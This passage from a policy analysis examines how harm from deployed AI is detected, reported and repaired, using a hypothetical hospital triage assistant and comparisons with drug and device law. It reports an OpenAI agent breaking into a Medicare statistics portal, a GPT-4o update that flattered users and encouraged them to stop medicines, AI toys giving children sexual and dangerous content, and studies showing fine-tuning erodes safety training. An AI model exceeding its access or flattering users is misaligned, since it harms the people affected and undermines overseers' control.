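Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring and reporting in 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, and removed deliberate misuse, pure misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that had little to do with how organisations supervise AI in use. Their sample is therefore more relevant to the triage patient than a simple count of incidents. Deepfakes alone made up about a quarter of the database in autumn 2025, judging by the totals in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

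A program then searched the text of each record for words that suggested compliance with nine provisions, including the AI Act's Article 72, on monitoring after sale, and Article 73, on reporting serious incidents. It found no evidence of such monitoring in 77.1% of the incidents, and no evidence of a report to the authorities in 82.9% of those serious enough for Article 73 to apply. Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts brought the other 456 to light.

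The two articles didn't yet cover any of these systems, and many of the incidents happened outside the EU, so these numbers don't show that 77% of companies broke the law. The program could also find only what journalists had reported, and few news stories describe a company's monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the database probably misses incidents that companies detect and fix before anyone else hears of them, which would inflate the share that outsiders found.

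Their most striking comparison is also their weakest. Of the incidents that companies detected themselves, 87.5% at least partly met the monitoring standard, compared with 5.3% of the rest. However, the program counted how an incident came to light as one of its two signs of monitoring, so incidents that companies detected themselves were likely to score well. A statistical test ruled out chance as the explanation, but it can't correct for this overlap.

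Once the harm became public, someone recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after outside pressure. Many organisations could evidently act once they had heard about a problem and had a reason to respond. The earlier steps, from noticing harm to getting the report to the right company, therefore look like the more common obstacle, at least for harms that reach the news.

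### What press reports leave out

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which press reports can be compared with a fuller record. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and to report how many miles their cars drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars for January 2019 to February 2025.

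The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. In 54% of the months, the database had no incidents, although companies reported at least one collision every month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would mean that they moved in step). Over a longer period, reports on self-driving cars came an average of 170 days after the events.

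Some of this gap is harmless, since newspapers have no reason to cover minor damage such as a scratched bumper. But the database also omits miles driven, so a reader can't tell whether more incidents mean the cars are less safe or there are more of them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* adds the mileage and shows that the incident rate per mile fell while the count stayed flat, although the fall could be due to chance.

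Car crashes should be easier for the press to cover than most AI failures, because they happen in the street, in front of witnesses, and the company's name is usually on the car. The triage assistant's mistakes appear on a hospital screen, and the patient may never learn that software played a part. Incident databases can show that a kind of failure is possible, and sometimes how a company responded, but not how often triage assistants fail, whether the rate is rising, or which base model the failures have in common.

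### Three months from a breach to the people affected

Even a developer that has all the records can be slow to notice harm. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using documents the government released to parliament.

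| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
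| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials hear of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that nobody was believed at that stage to have accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The first delay was in finding the breach. OpenAI had trained the agent and was running it, so it could examine the evidence without going through a customer or cloud host. It still took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review that covered billions of evaluation and training runs. If a customer had been running the agent under ordinary 30-day logging, OpenAI might have deleted its copy of the evidence by then.

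The second delay was in passing the report on. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The national officials who needed to know weren't told for about another week. This was a security breach by the developer's own agent, so it's a poor guide to how quickly medical errors would be discovered. But a developer would start from a worse position if it had only a log of a customer's exchange and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

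### Reports from the people affected

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues use this case to show that users can notice what a developer's tests missed.

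The flattery case is a poor guide to other faults because the flattery affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Reports of a dull fault that affects only a few people won't spread like that. The misread phrase would turn up about twice a year in each hospital, and a nurse who posted about it would attract little attention.

Dai and colleagues propose a standing system instead. Anyone who uses a product or is affected by it could report a bad experience, and an administrator would pool the reports, look for patterns and act on them. The developer, a large customer or an outside body such as a government could run the system. In their example, a hospital group collects reports on an AI scribe, a tool that writes up doctors' appointments. If the reports showed that the scribe often made mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, the group could warn its doctors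 and tell the scribe's maker.

Dai and colleagues use the American system for reporting vaccine side effects as their model. Officials there compare the number of reports of a condition with the number they would expect anyway, which is how inflammation of the heart muscle stood out after some COVID-19 vaccinations. Reports of harm from an AI system would need a similar baseline, because very ill patients sometimes deteriorate in waiting rooms even when no software is involved. Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

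*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that regulators could use their existing powers to address some of the risks that a reporting system reveals, and that the reports would also show where those powers are insufficient. For instance, a health regulator could use device law to act against a dangerous triage assistant, but perhaps not against the developer of its base model.

### Linking records that different firms hold

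Reports would be more useful if regulators could connect them with other firms' data. Stein and colleagues call this interconnected monitoring, and they want governments to organise it. A host could report how much each industry uses a model, and an application provider could report what its product is for and which tools the product can use.

In the triage case, the hospital would report the harm, the software firm would supply the number of rankings, and the host would identify which other products used the same model. A regulator could then calculate the assistant's error rate and check the insurer's claims tool for the same problem.

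Governments already collect comparable data in other industries. Britain's statistics office receives combined data from payment companies, and the law lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with doing this for AI. Users expect their conversations to be private, and figures on usage by industry could show competitors where to find customers. Criminals could also learn from detailed incident reports which methods work.

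The design of the forms is a smaller obstacle. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft form for high-risk products focuses on product details, including the EU database number, serial or batch number, and software version. To connect the hospital's report with the insurer's, a regulator would also need the name and version of the base model. No one has settled whether a fault that recurs in 200 hospitals counts as one incident or 200. If it counts as one, the regulator won't know how many times the fault occurred, which would show how serious it is.

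### Side effects that doctors don't report

Drug regulators solved many of these design problems decades ago. They have standard forms, a database and a company that must read the reports, but they still don't hear about most side effects.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reported reactions with a fuller count. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors were not reliably better at reporting serious harm. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was still 85%.

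The 94% figure comes from studies that used different methods and covered different drugs, so it doesn't apply everywhere. Many of the missing reports would have described familiar side effects, adding little to what regulators know. A handful of reports can reveal a new danger if the reaction is rare and distinctive enough, but they can't show how common the reaction is.

*Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras, 2009) reviewed 45 studies of why doctors and other health workers don't report adverse reactions. The most common reason was the belief that only severe reactions need a report. Others lacked time, feared looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion, or thought that a single case would add nothing. In about two thirds of the studies, doctors didn't report because they couldn't be sure that the drug was the cause.

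So doctors often notice the harm but don't recognise it as something to report, or don't pass it on. Logs would not solve this problem for AI. They preserve the exchange without any effort from the nurse, but the nurse still has to suspect that the assistant contributed to the harm. Nurses may also be less likely to suspect an assistant than a drug. If a patient turns yellow after starting a new tablet, the tablet is an obvious possible cause, but a patient who deteriorates in a waiting room may just have been very ill, or the department may have been short of staff.

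If hospitals reported AI failures at the median rate that studies found for drug side effects, they would report 12 of the 200 misread notes each year. Most of the hundred hospitals would report none, and the rest would probably report one each.

However, software firms have a remedy that drug companies mostly lack. With the hospital's permission, the firm could automatically compare each ranking with what happened to the patient over the next day. If the assistant had ranked a patient as able to wait and the patient then went to intensive care, the case would go on a list for a doctor to review, without anyone having to notice or report it. The comparison wouldn't prove that the assistant was at fault, but it would bring the case to someone qualified to judge. The firm would need access to patients' records, which privacy rules or the hospital's contract might prevent.

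### Late reports from drug companies

Drug companies do better than doctors at passing reports on, probably because they have a deadline, paid safety staff and a licence they could lose. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014 that companies had to send to the FDA within 15 days. About 10% arrived late, including about 40,000 concerning patients who had died. Reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

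This figure leaves out reports that companies never sent, and it relies on the dates companies gave for receiving the information. Even so, nine in ten reports arrived on time, which compares well with doctors' record.

The same failure could easily recur in AI. A log records when the assistant ranked the patient, but not when someone at the software firm understood what had happened. Unlike drug law, the AI Act makes reporting depend on a likely causal link. A firm unsure whether the base model, its own fine-tuning or the nurse's note was to blame could therefore spend weeks investigating, believing that its deadline had not yet arrived.

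Late reports do less damage than missing ones. If hospitals report 12 of the 200 cases and the software firm passes on 90% of those in time, about 11 reports arrive on time. If the firm passed on all 12 in time, that would add one more. If the hospitals instead reported twice as many cases and the firm still passed on 90% in time, about 22 would arrive on time.

### The reports that Roche did not assess

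In 2012, British inspectors found that the Swiss drug company Roche had never properly assessed some 80,000 reports from a programme it sponsored in the United States to support patients taking its medicines. The European Medicines Agency announced that the reports included 15,161 deaths. Nobody knew whether the medicines had contributed to any of these deaths, because many of the patients were seriously ill and Roche had not done the assessment meant to find out.

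The agency later concluded that the missing assessments didn't change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines it reviewed. That was lucky for patients, because the system had failed to get the reports past the one company with a legal duty to examine them.

One likely reason is that the information arrived through a programme set up to help patients, not to monitor safety. AI companies have many such channels. A nurse might complain to the software firm's help desk, press a thumbs-down button or mention the problem to a salesperson, and whoever receives the complaint may not think of it as a safety report. Similarly, OpenAI held records of its agent in the Medicare portal for weeks before anyone examined them. But OpenAI looked for problems on its own initiative, whereas it took an inspection to expose Roche's backlog.

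AI companies have less excuse for a backlog than Roche had. A language model could pick out the complaints that mention harm from a set of 80,000 in a few hours, but it would need instructions about what to look for. A search for product faults might miss "The patient got worse and we don't know why" because it contains no complaint about software. A qualified person would also have to interpret the selected reports.

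The case also shows that inspections can uncover reports a company hasn't submitted. Regulators who relied on Roche's own submissions would have had no way to know that any were missing. The inspectors found them because they had the right to go through the company's records.

### Hospitals that did not report harm from devices

The closest parallel to an AI deployer is an American hospital that uses medical devices. Since the early 1990s, federal law has required hospitals to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have contributed to it. They must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, which must then tell the FDA. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the device was responsible. Article 26 of the AI Act gives deployers much the same role on paper.

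In the mid-2010s, the FDA learned of two serious dangers that this system should have revealed earlier. Some reusable scopes for examining the digestive tract had spread infections between patients, and a tool for removing growths from the womb had spread undetected cancer. The agency began inspecting 17 hospitals in December 2015. In October 2016, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of its device centre, reported that some hospitals had not sent in required reports of deaths or serious injuries, and some had no adequate procedures for doing so. Staff were often unaware of the rules or untrained in them. Shuren thought these hospitals were probably not unusual.

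The inspections show that a legal duty can exist for a quarter of a century without reaching the staff who have to carry it out. The hospitals had noticed and treated the infections, but they failed to recognise that some of them called for a device report, or failed to pass them on. The inspections can't show what share of all hospitals fail to report, because seventeen hospitals are a small sample and the FDA had not picked them at random.

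This would probably recur with AI and could be worse. A scope has a serial number, and an infection-control nurse can test it for bacteria. An AI ranking disappears from the screen when the patient moves on, and staff may see it as advice they chose to follow rather than a device that failed. A hospital may also use dozens of AI products, some inside its ordinary records system, without having a list of them.

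When a nurse overrules the assistant, a button could let them send a report with the note, the ranking and the model version already attached. This would save time, which health workers say they lack, and capture the near misses that Sidhu and colleagues say no widely used AI system now collects. It wouldn't help in the case of the patient with the blood infection, because the staff followed the ranking.

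### How the four positions fare

Developers are poorly placed to learn of harm, which weakens the case for placing the main duties on them. A developer may have a complete record of the exchange and still not know what happened to the patient. With zero data retention, most cloud hosting or open weights, it may not even have the record. But once someone describes the fault, a developer with logs can look for it across all its customers, which no hospital or software firm can do. A law that relied on developers would therefore have to make sure that other people's reports reached them.

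Supporters of use-based rules are right that the hospital is best placed to notice harm. But the device inspections suggest that knowledge of the setting, a duty to report and an expert regulator are not enough, since the hospitals had all three and still left harm unreported. Giving AI deployers a duty to report without also providing training, a simple form or automatic checks on outcomes would probably have the same result.

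In one respect, the evidence fits the position that duties should be divided by control, because different organisations usually hold the information about the exchange, the patient's outcome and the model. The evidence also shows the main risk, that a report can be lost whenever one organisation has to pass it to another. The hospital could tell the software firm, which might decide that its own fine-tuning was to blame and never tell the developer. Anyone who divides the duties therefore also has to require each party to pass on what it learns, even when the cause is still uncertain.

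The case for making one company answerable is strongest for forwarding and assessing reports. Drug companies with a named responsibility met their deadlines about nine times in ten, and in the Roche case inspectors knew whose records to open. But most side effects still go unreported under the same system, so naming a company does little to help doctors or nurses recognise harm. The company would need its own way to learn patients' outcomes, and staff and patients would need a way to report to the regulator directly.

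## Who can repair a fault

A fault report helps patients only if it reaches a company that can repair the fault. Which company can do so depends on the remedy and on how the firm behind the triage assistant accesses the model.

### Remedies under each form of access

Retraining the base model is the most thorough remedy, but also the slowest. Fine-tuning takes less time and may be enough. A filter can block or flag certain requests or answers without changing the model. A firm can also change the instructions that accompany every request, for example to explain an abbreviation. If no correction is ready, someone can go back to an earlier version, warn users, suspend a customer's access or withdraw the product.

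| Remedy | Developer's own interface | Cloud host | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the base model | Developer | Developer, which must then get the new version to the host | Anyone with the skill and computing power, but only for their own copy |
| Fine-tune again | Software firm, if the developer offers fine-tuning | Software firm, if the host offers it | Software firm |
| Filter requests and answers | Developer for all customers; software firm for its own product | Developer or host, depending on their agreement; software firm for its own product | Whoever runs the model |
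| Change the instructions | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |
| Warn users | Developer can write to its customers, software firm to its hospitals | Host can also write to its customers | Developer can publish a notice; software firm can write to its hospitals |
| Suspend a customer's access | Developer | Host | Nobody, unless the customer runs the model on a host's machines |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer, or the software firm while that version is still on offer | Host, or the software firm while that version is still on offer | Anyone who kept a copy |
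| Withdraw the product | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm |

The hospital's own options are the same in every column. It can stop using the assistant or have a nurse check each ranking.

A developer that hosts its model can also restrict it without shutting it down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list many ways to do this, including capping the number of requests, limiting how much text the model can take in at once, and banning high-stakes uses. A developer could also cut off most customers but keep the service running for approved ones, such as emergency services. A full shutdown can break the products that depend on a model, and in some industries, such as health care, people could die as a result. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers in advance, and to put the right to restrict a model into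 their contracts.

They also worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but few other companies had had time to build anything on either.

Correcting the base model doesn't automatically repair every product that uses it. A product that calls the developer's standard model gets the correction when it moves to the new version. Fine-tuning produces a separate version, which keeps the faults the base model had when the fine-tuning was done. The triage firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected model before any hospital benefited. The argument that one correction by the developer can reach everyone is therefore strongest for customers that have changed the model least. A filter on the developer's servers could cover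 the fine-tuned versions too, but it couldn't correct how a model interprets a phrase.

### When fine-tuning weakens safeguards

The triage firm might itself try to correct the misreading by fine-tuning the model on notes that contain the phrase. This could create a different fault, because even ordinary fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers with nothing harmful deliberately included. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small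 version of Meta's Llama 2.

Later work found the same effect with narrower tasks, which are closer to what a software firm would do. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and a Mistral model on school mathematics problems, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on code. Both models became more likely to answer harmful requests, especially when the training data included some harmful examples. The paper treats the problem as a kind of forgetting, in which learning the new task erodes earlier safety training, and adapts methods from research on how models can learn new things without losing old ones.

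A flaw in the training data can also affect answers unrelated to the task. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. A firm that trained on past emergency cases without removing the badly handled ones might not think to check the model's answers on other subjects.

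Researchers have several explanations for why safeguards are so fragile. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small part of the model, so a little new training can undo it. The model may also drift back towards its original training data, which is far larger than the safety data. The paper tries to score training examples by how much they weaken safety, which could let a firm remove the worst ones before training. The cause is not settled, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) was still investigating it in September 2026.

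More training may not fully reverse the damage from fine-tuning. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that had picked up harmful behaviour from fine-tuning on a dataset called Faces. When shown an unrelated picture, the model described a skydiving scene that wasn't there, and an automatic grader gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless examples, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped answer that scored 55. This is a single example, and the first round of training was not ordinary fine-tuning, but it is a reason not to assume that a second round will repair the damage from the first.

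People also remove safeguards on purpose. A developer or host that offers fine-tuning as a service can at least screen the training data and test the result, but neither can do so when someone fine-tunes a model on their own computer.

These experiments measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, not whether it ranks patients correctly. The two models in *Unforgotten Safety* are also much smaller and older than those a triage firm would probably buy now, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. But its direction has been consistent enough to justify a modest duty: a firm that fine-tunes a model should repeat the safety tests as well as the medical ones. Only the firm is sure to have the finished version. The developer already has suitable tests, which the firm could run at little cost if the developer shared them.

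### One update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a developer can act when it controls both the model and the product. The company began releasing the update to ChatGPT on 24 April and completed the release the next day (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

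By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm within hours. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

OpenAI owned the model and the product, and it still had the old version. It didn't need a customer to approve the change, repeat any fine-tuning or retest a medical device. OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence of how soon a similar correction would reach products other companies had built on GPT-4o.

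The same control had let the fault reach everyone within two days. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the flattery, since people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them.

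Since then, OpenAI has promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, and to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT. Advance notice could be as valuable to a downstream firm as a quick rollback, because the firm could test the new version before its customers used it.

### A teddy bear and its supplier

In November 2025, OpenAI used a blunter remedy on another company's product. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o by default. It told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations of up to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up new ones itself.

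OpenAI had rules against this. It told the testers that it monitors its services for violations and gives companies tools to detect harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toy makers had to use those tools. The toy maker's choices made a difference. A toy rocket from another company, Curio, refused most of the same questions, although Curio also lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive children's data.

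The group published its findings on 13 November. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had cut off FoloToy, and FoloToy stopped selling all its toys while it carried out a safety audit (Futurism, *Not Playing Around*). OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid any use that endangers or sexualises minors (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*).

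The suspension was quick, but it affected only part of the product. Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a website, and the bear's most detailed instructions for lighting a match had come from a Mistral model that OpenAI couldn't switch off. FoloToy could also change suppliers. AFP reported that the company's website said at one point that the bear ran on a chatbot from a platform owned by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

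FoloToy resumed sales later in November, after what it described as a full week of review and testing. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that customers could now choose GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, though neither company would confirm that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. By 12 December, PIRG reported that the bear no longer explained sexual kinks or how to light matches (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*).

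FoloToy said it had strengthened its filters and safety rules, and it had apparently also replaced the model, so outsiders can't tell which change made the difference. OpenAI's suspension gave FoloToy a strong reason to repair the bear but didn't itself repair it. A developer's power to cut off a customer may often work this way, by putting pressure on the firm that can make the detailed changes.

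That pressure works only on a customer the developer can identify. In December 2025, PIRG reported that another toy, Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, would also talk about sexual kinks. Alilo advertised the toy as running on an OpenAI model, but OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no traffic from the company's domain, and was investigating. A year later, the bunny was one of two toys out of seven that gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers and told them where to find dangerous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Both toys' safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on.

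A retailer succeeded where the developer had not. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports, citing the advocacy group Fairplay, that Amazon removed AI toys made by Alilo, Curio, Miko and several other brands in early December 2026. Amazon now requires brands to get approval before they sell such toys. It didn't need to know which model was inside a toy or whether the maker had told the truth about it. But Amazon missed a few toys, according to Fairplay, and a retailer can't stop a child from talking to a toy already at home.

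### Copies that nobody can recall

If FoloToy had run an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer could not have suspended its access. The developer can take the file off its own website and ask others to do the same, but this does not affect copies people have already saved. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions they propose would be "largely unenforceable".

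People also fine-tune saved copies of a model, compress them to run on cheaper machines and publish the results under new names. Each version can inherit a fault in the original. If the developer publishes a corrected model, someone has to repeat the fine-tuning or compression for every version, and many of the people who made those versions will have lost interest.

Open weights protect a careful software firm from having the developer suddenly replace its model. The firm can keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes, study a fault in it directly and repair its own copy, but it loses the chance that someone else will make the repair.

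### Corrections that break a tested product

Correcting a fault upstream can also cause harm. Suppose the developer fixes the misread phrase, and the triage firm repeats its fine-tuning on the corrected model. The new assistant ranks the 200 affected patients properly each year, but retraining usually changes other behavior too. If the assistant also ranks one in every 2,000 of the other patients differently, about 2,000 of the 4 million patients are affected. If a tenth of those changes are for the worse, 200 patients are worse off, as many as the correction helped.

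The firm would struggle to notice. These patients would be as rare as the misread phrase was, so a test on 5,000 randomly chosen notes would probably miss them all.

A firm that has validated a product, or shown by testing that it is fit for its purpose, may not want the developer's correction at once, because it must test the new version first. The developer can help by offering the old and new versions side by side for a few months, but patients remain exposed to the known fault while the firm runs its tests. If the fault lets criminals steal medical records, the developer may reasonably refuse to wait.

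A better option for the software firm is to write a few lines of code that replace the misread phrase with plain words before the note reaches the model. The firm can test this on every old note that contains the phrase, and the ranking of every other patient stays the same. This repair is safer than the developer's, at least for the firm's own product, but it is less complete, and the insurer and the pharmacy would still need the developer.

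Some products can't work without an upstream service. In 2024, the company behind Moxie, an $800 talking robot for children, went out of business, and the robots stopped working. Harding recounts that parents had to tell their children they could no longer talk to the robot. A hospital would face a more dangerous version of this problem if it had let its staff lose the habit of ranking patients themselves.

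### Generic drugs and the label they must copy

Drug law has decades of precedent on companies that sell a product they aren't allowed to change. In the United States, a generic medicine must have the same active ingredient as the brand-name original and, with few exceptions, the same label. Generics now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, so most patients take a medicine whose maker didn't write its warnings.

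The brand maker has more freedom. If it learns of a new danger, it can strengthen its warning at once while asking the FDA for approval. The Supreme Court relied on this power in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of an arm after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it reached an artery. The label mentioned the danger but didn't tell clinicians to use a slower drip. Wyeth argued that federal law blocked her lawsuit because the FDA had approved the label. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that Wyeth remained responsible for the warning because it could have strengthened it without waiting for the FDA.

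Two years later, the same reasoning protected generic makers. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, for several years. They argued that the label should have carried a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled against them 5–4 because federal law didn't let the generic makers strengthen the label on their own. The FDA had told the Court that a generic maker that saw a need for a stronger warning should propose one to the agency. The majority held that this made no difference because the label would have changed only if the FDA had agreed.

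The ruling made a patient's right to sue depend on whether the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug or a generic. If the two women had received the brand-name drug, they could have sued its maker under *Wyeth*. Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, acknowledged that the difference "makes little sense" from their point of view.

*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) dealt with the medicine itself. Karen Bartlett took a generic painkiller, sulindac, and suffered a rare reaction that destroyed much of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury awarded her $21 million because it found the drug unreasonably dangerous. The Supreme Court overturned the award, again by five votes to four, because Mutual could change neither the drug's chemistry nor its label. A lower court had reasoned that Mutual could have stopped selling the drug. The majority rejected this because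 a company can always stop selling, so federal law would never protect anyone from conflicting duties.

### A proposal to give generic makers the power

In November 2013, the FDA proposed to let generic makers strengthen their warnings the same way brand makers could. A generic maker would have sent its new warning to the FDA and the brand maker, and the labels could have differed until the FDA chose one wording for all makers. The proposal would have removed the main reason for the *Mensing* ruling, so patients could probably have sued generic makers again.

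Generic drug makers objected that the change would expose them to costly lawsuits and raise prices. Critics also feared that different warnings on versions of the same medicine would confuse doctors. The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018.

The rule that generics must copy the brand's label works worst when the brand maker stops selling the drug, which often happens once cheaper copies have taken its customers. The company with the most freedom to update the label has then left the market, while the generics may stay on sale for decades. The FDA can then order generic makers to add a safety warning, and a 2020 law gave it more power to require them to update outdated labels. But it is then largely up to the FDA to start the change, and it has thousands of other labels to watch.

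California's highest court took a different approach in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). A pregnant woman had taken generic terbutaline, an asthma drug that doctors also used to delay early labour, and her twins later showed developmental disorders. The twins claimed that Novartis, which had once owned the brand-name version, knew or should have known of the danger to unborn children and failed to warn of it. Novartis hadn't made the pills, and it had sold the brand to another company in 2001, about six years before the woman took the drug.

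The court let the case go ahead. All seven judges agreed that a brand maker owes a duty to people who take the generic, because the brand maker controls the warning that the generic must copy. They split four to three on whether Novartis could still be liable for its own earlier failure to warn after it had sold the brand. The twins would still have had to prove that the drug caused their injuries and that Novartis was negligent. Most American courts that have considered the question have refused to hold brand makers liable for injuries caused by other companies' pills.

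### Duties without the power to act

A duty to warn does little for patients if the company that owes it isn't allowed to change the warning. The Supreme Court excused the generic makers, which was fair to them but left Mensing and Demahy without the remedy that Levine had. The FDA tried to let generic makers change their warnings, while California moved the duty to the company that already could. Either the FDA's or California's approach would protect patients better than only excusing the generic makers.

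A modifier is in a much stronger position than a generic maker, as the triage firm shows.

| Action | American generic maker | Medical software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the warning | Not on its own | Yes, the same day |
| Change its product | Very little | Yes, through instructions, filters and fine-tuning |
| Correct the original | No | Not if the developer hosts the model; with open weights, only in its own copy |
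| Tell whoever can correct it | Yes, it can write to the FDA | Yes, it can write to the developer |
| Stop selling | Yes, but *Bartlett* refused to count this as a way to comply | Yes, and EU law will sometimes require it |

The firm therefore can't claim the generic makers' excuse for most of its product. If it knows about the misread phrase, it can warn the hospitals, replace the phrase before the model sees it, or switch the assistant off. The excuse applies only to the fault in the base model, and even then the firm can report the fault to the developer. In *Mensing*, the court gave little weight to a duty to ask someone else for a change. Such a duty would matter more in AI, where the developer may have no other way to learn about the fault.

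Conflicting warnings are hardly a concern for modified models. The FDA's critics reasonably worried about them for drugs, because a pharmacist may give the same patient one company's version of a drug one month and another's the next. But two triage assistants built on the same model are different products, and a hospital would expect their warnings to differ.

The case is harder when the firm knows about a fault but can't work around it. The assistant might misjudge patients with a rare blood disease however the firm changes its instructions, yet still rank other patients better than tired staff do at night. Withdrawing the assistant could then harm more patients than it protected. The firm should warn the hospitals and have nurses check patients with the disease, but only the developer could repair the model. If the law gave the developer no duty to respond, those patients would be in much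 the same position as Mensing.

Developers can also limit modifiers' power to repair faults, either by forbidding customers in their terms from changing certain filters or by no longer offering fine-tuning. A customer bound by such terms is in a position closer to that of a generic maker, although the restriction comes from a private company rather than Congress. Lawmakers could respond by making the developer responsible for repairing any fault that its own terms or technical limits prevent customers from repairing. A developer could still restrict changes for good reasons, but it would take on more of the repair work by doing so.

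The *Novartis* ruling is most relevant to models that their developers have retired. If the developer hosted the model, products that depended on it must switch to another model or shut down. Open-weight copies can stay in use for years, as generic drugs can after the brand-name version has left the market. Unlike a generic maker, a modifier can change its own copy, but it may lack the developer's knowledge of the model. By the California court's reasoning, a developer that knew of a serious fault while it still supported the model, and told nobody, could remain liable for failing to disclose it even after it stopped supporting the model.

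One objection to the ruling was that Novartis had earned nothing from the pills in question. The developer of a free open-weight model could likewise object that it earns nothing from a triage assistant a stranger built with the model, so it may be fairer to limit the developer's duty to disclosing known faults and publishing a correction if it has one. A developer that hosts its model is paid for the requests it answers and can still change the model, so it has a much weaker case for leaving repairs to its customers.

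## Whether contracts and liability can carry the division

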